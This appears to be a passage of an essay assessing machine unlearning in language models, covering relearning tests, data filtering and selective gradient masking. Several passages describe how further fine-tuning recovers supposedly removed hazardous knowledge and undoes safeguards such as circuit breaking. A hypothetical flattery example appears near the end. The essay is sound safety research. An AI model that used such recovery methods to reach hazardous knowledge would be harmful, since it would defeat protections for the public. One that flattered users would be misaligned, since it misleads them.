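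Murre and Chessa prove that savings don't depend on how well someone first learned the material if memory strength grows steadily with study time. That assumption seems to hold for Ebbinghaus's data, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for a neural network, so savings of 20% may not mean the same thing in different experiments.

Ebbinghaus also had to practise for a long time before his experiments, because people get better at learning syllables in general, and this improvement can look like savings. Language model researchers can deal with the problem more directly by taking $L$ from a model that never saw the material.

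Zhou (2026) made this comparison in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, using single invented facts and a small language model. Some models learned a fact. Others saw the same names and possible answers equally often, but never the link between them. All of them then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made the original facts harder to recall. Afterwards, the models that had learned a fact relearned it faster than the others learned it. Models that had first learned a wrong answer to the same question didn't have this advantage, so familiarity with the question doesn't seem to explain the result. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer training updates than learning one the model had never seen. But the forgetting was only partial, and Zhou doesn't claim to have identified how the model stored anything.

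Savings in relearning can also remain after performance has fallen almost completely. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted into a new country. After switching from German to French, a model soon predicted German words barely better than it did from scrambled audio. Yet models that had switched languages relearned their first one 14% faster than models new to that language learned it.

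The traces were mainly in the lowest layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds. Replacing those layers with layers from a model without the early exposure removed much of the advantage. The model had therefore probably retained a way of processing German sounds rather than a set of German words. Similarly, a model may relearn hazardous biology quickly because it has retained a lot of ordinary biology, even if no hazardous facts remain. The comparison model therefore needs to have been trained on all the harmless material too.

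A model can be slow to relearn knowledge that was never erased. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and then trained on data without some of its rules. At first they could relearn most of the missing rules much faster than an untrained network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after much longer training. At every stage, though, the simplest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because the networks first had to undo their suppression. A developer could also cause slow relearning without erasing anything, by deliberately making a model hard to retrain.

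### Facts that return after training on other facts

Another weakness of relearning tests is that they train the model on the same facts whose removal they are supposed to test. Deeb and Roger avoided this by training the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others.

They begin with an exact definition of removal. Imagine two histories, one in which the WHO dates from 1948 and one in which it dates from 1949. A developer trains a model in each and then applies the same unlearning method to both. If the method truly removes the date, nobody can tell from the resulting weights which history a model came from. In symbols,

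$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct date, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge, and it doesn't mention location at all.

Researchers can't directly calculate how much information about a fact remains in a large model's weights. Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts that should not help a model learn one another, and measured whether retraining an unlearned model on some of them restored the rest. They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using facts from its original training. With unlearning settings that largely preserved the model's other abilities, its accuracy on the remaining facts after retraining was at least 88% of what the original model reached after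 the same extra training. The unlearning methods had apparently left most of the information in the weights.

The 88% recovery rate overstates how much of the knowledge came back, because both the original and recovered scores include correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a recovered score of 52.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would have regained about 79% of its original advantage over guessing, which is still most of it.

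In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on these birthdays, compared with 82% on similar ones the model was meant to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Unlearning had not changed the layers trained on the birthdays, so the fall to 35% was not evidence that the information was gone.

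Recently learned facts seem to be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays in the ordinary way and then applied unlearning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is little or no recovery because guessing alone gives at least 25%. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also reports that models that handle both images and text lose recently taught facts much more quickly than older knowledge. The AI Engram scores on invented authors came from recently taught facts, so they may be weak evidence about biology that a model learned from thousands of documents.

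Later studies found the same kind of recovery with other material. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applied a similar test to 18 concepts, training on related text that left out the answers, and interpreted any recovery as a sign that the unlearning method had suppressed the concept without removing it. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments on invented authors, forgotten names returned more readily after training on similarly structured sentences about other people than after training on other facts about the same people. Unlearning was harder to reverse when it used more varied wordings. Suppression may therefore depend partly on sentence structure, much as the "knowledge neurons" Chen and colleagues found depended on the wording of a question.

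*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines the recovery of erased knowledge in networks small enough for researchers to follow individual weights. Training on unrelated material moved the relevant weights almost entirely along the same line as the erasure had. This suggests that the erasure had moved the weights a short distance, and that other training could move them back.

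The test can miss facts that a model still stores, because an unlearning method might hide each fact separately, so that training on some wouldn't bring back the others. A model can also recover facts by inferring them from the ones it is trained on. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies networks that represent facts as links between named things, compares each unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten facts. After the same further training, even the retrained model recovered some of them. Researchers should therefore count only recovery beyond what such a model shows. In Deeb and Roger's similar control with the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2%.

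### Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer who never trains a model on hazardous material doesn't have to find that knowledge in the model afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

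The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Their biology scores were at chance when the test listed no options and instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

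One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that hazardous text produces quite different activations from before. It left more of the hazardous knowledge in place than filtering did. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. Before that training, models with circuit breaking had scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions, so a developer looking only at this test would have wrongly concluded that the models with circuit breaking knew less.

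Filtering has limits too. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when given one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied passages at the same time. The models were also weak, with the unfiltered one scoring only a little above 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and the filters removed a good deal of harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps of further training is not many in absolute terms, and that a different attack might do better than theirs.

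A developer who relies on filtering still has to provide evidence, but about the training documents rather than the weights. The main uncertainties are how much hazardous material the filter missed and how much a model could work out from the remaining text.

### Choosing the location during training

Filters make mistakes, and a large model may learn a lot from the few documents that get through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore let the model train on unwanted material but confine what it learns to weights chosen in advance. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. For biology, it treats three groups of text differently:

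| Text | Weights that process it | Weights that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets these weights to zero.

The unlabelled text in the third row may contain biology, but by then the reserved weights already respond strongly to biology, so this text mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled, the rest of the model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as the models got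 larger, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

For the biology test, the team trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. After removal, they trained the model on biology again and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained normally on everything:

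| How the team removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

This is close to an Ebbinghaus experiment. If we take the strictly filtered model's 350 steps as $L$, savings are $(350-50)/350\approx86\%$ after RMU and zero after gradient masking. The masked model had trained on every biology article, yet it relearned biology no faster than a model trained on none of them. The filtered models still learned some biology from articles on other subjects, so the true savings after RMU may be slightly higher.

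Damage to the rest of the model could also slow relearning. Shilov and colleagues tested this by comparing the masked model with filtered models whose training they stopped early to make their general performance equally poor. In the later stages, the masked model relearned biology at about the same rate as the filtered model trained without biology articles. This supports the claim that the masked model had lost about as much biology as simple filtering would have kept out, though perhaps less than strict filtering would have.

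Of the methods in this area, gradient masking comes closest to justifying the inference that deleting knowledge where it is stored removes it from the model, because training put the knowledge in a chosen place and the relearning test checked that little was left elsewhere. But the method locates a whole subject rather than any single fact, and it needs about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues didn't test dangerous knowledge itself. They measured how well their models predicted text, because models this small score too poorly on WMDP-Bio for the results to mean much. They expect that, as with filtering, a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

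Unlike filtering, the method can produce two versions of a model from one training run. The model keeps the knowledge until the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, so trusted medical researchers can get the full version and everyone else a restricted one.

### "Does not know" and "the goal is in this feature"

A statement such as "the model does not know X" can mean at least four things:

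- The model failed a particular test of X.
- No prompt that the testers tried made it state X.
- Training it on other facts didn't bring X back.
- It learns X no faster than a model that never saw it.

Each of the four conditions requires its own evidence, and a safety case should specify which one it relies on. A filtered model could meet all four and still explain X to a user who pastes in an article about it.

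Claims about goals are harder to assess. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active when a model flatters its users, and suppressing it stops the flattery in their tests. They might report that this feature stores the goal of pleasing users. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for the thing in the world that it represents. This feature might represent flattery as a topic, or the user's mood, without directing the model towards anything. Even if it does drive the flattery in these tests, the model may still please users without it in other situations, for instance by leaving out bad news.

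A model may also acquire goals differently from facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering has been much less effective against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests than against scientific knowledge. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a general tendency can emerge without any particular set of them. If so, success in removing knowledge is weak evidence that anyone can remove a goal.

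The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about names of this kind in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He criticised researchers who labelled parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and called such labels "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a web page on the phrase, quotes McDermott's remedy, which was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something.

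The name "unlearning" describes what researchers hope the procedure does. If they called it G0034 and reported that a model scored 26% on a biology test afterwards, few readers would conclude that the biology was gone. Melanie Mitchell gives a similar warning about the names of tests in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). A dataset with "question answering" in its name led to headlines about machines that beat humans at answering questions. WMDP is a more careful name because the P stands for "proxy", but people can easily leave that word out when they summarise the results.

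### The case for shorthand

Researchers can reply that such words are harmless because specialists know what they mean, just as astronomers talk about sunrise without believing that the sun goes round the earth. The alternatives are also clumsy. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) argues against describing language models in human terms, but concedes that those terms are easier to use, if less precise. It found them in 32 of 81 conference abstracts on language models, so avoiding them would require much of the field to write differently.

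Researchers can also do useful work on a model without a theory of storage. A probe that detects hazardous requests in the activations can trigger a refusal, and developers can judge it by how many of those requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. An edit that updates the name of a prime minister is useful if the model's answers improve and nothing else gets worse, wherever the old name was. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that there may be no single true way to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should judge each division by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what the network does.

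Deeb and Roger accept that some uses of unlearning don't need complete removal, and that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. RMU could stop a casual user from getting an answer even if the answer is still in the weights.

This is a good defence of the methods and of the words as labels for them, but a weaker defence of using the words as premises. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Mitchell's concern that such language can mislead scientists as well as the public, so expertise may not be enough protection. One way to check an argument is to replace the word with the measurement behind it. "We removed the hazardous knowledge, so it is safe to publish the weights" then becomes "The model scored 26% on 868 multiple-choice questions, so it is safe to publish the weights." That score is no reason to think the model would still score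 26% after further training. It would be better evidence of safety if the company kept the weights private and monitored how people used the model, because outsiders then couldn't retrain it.
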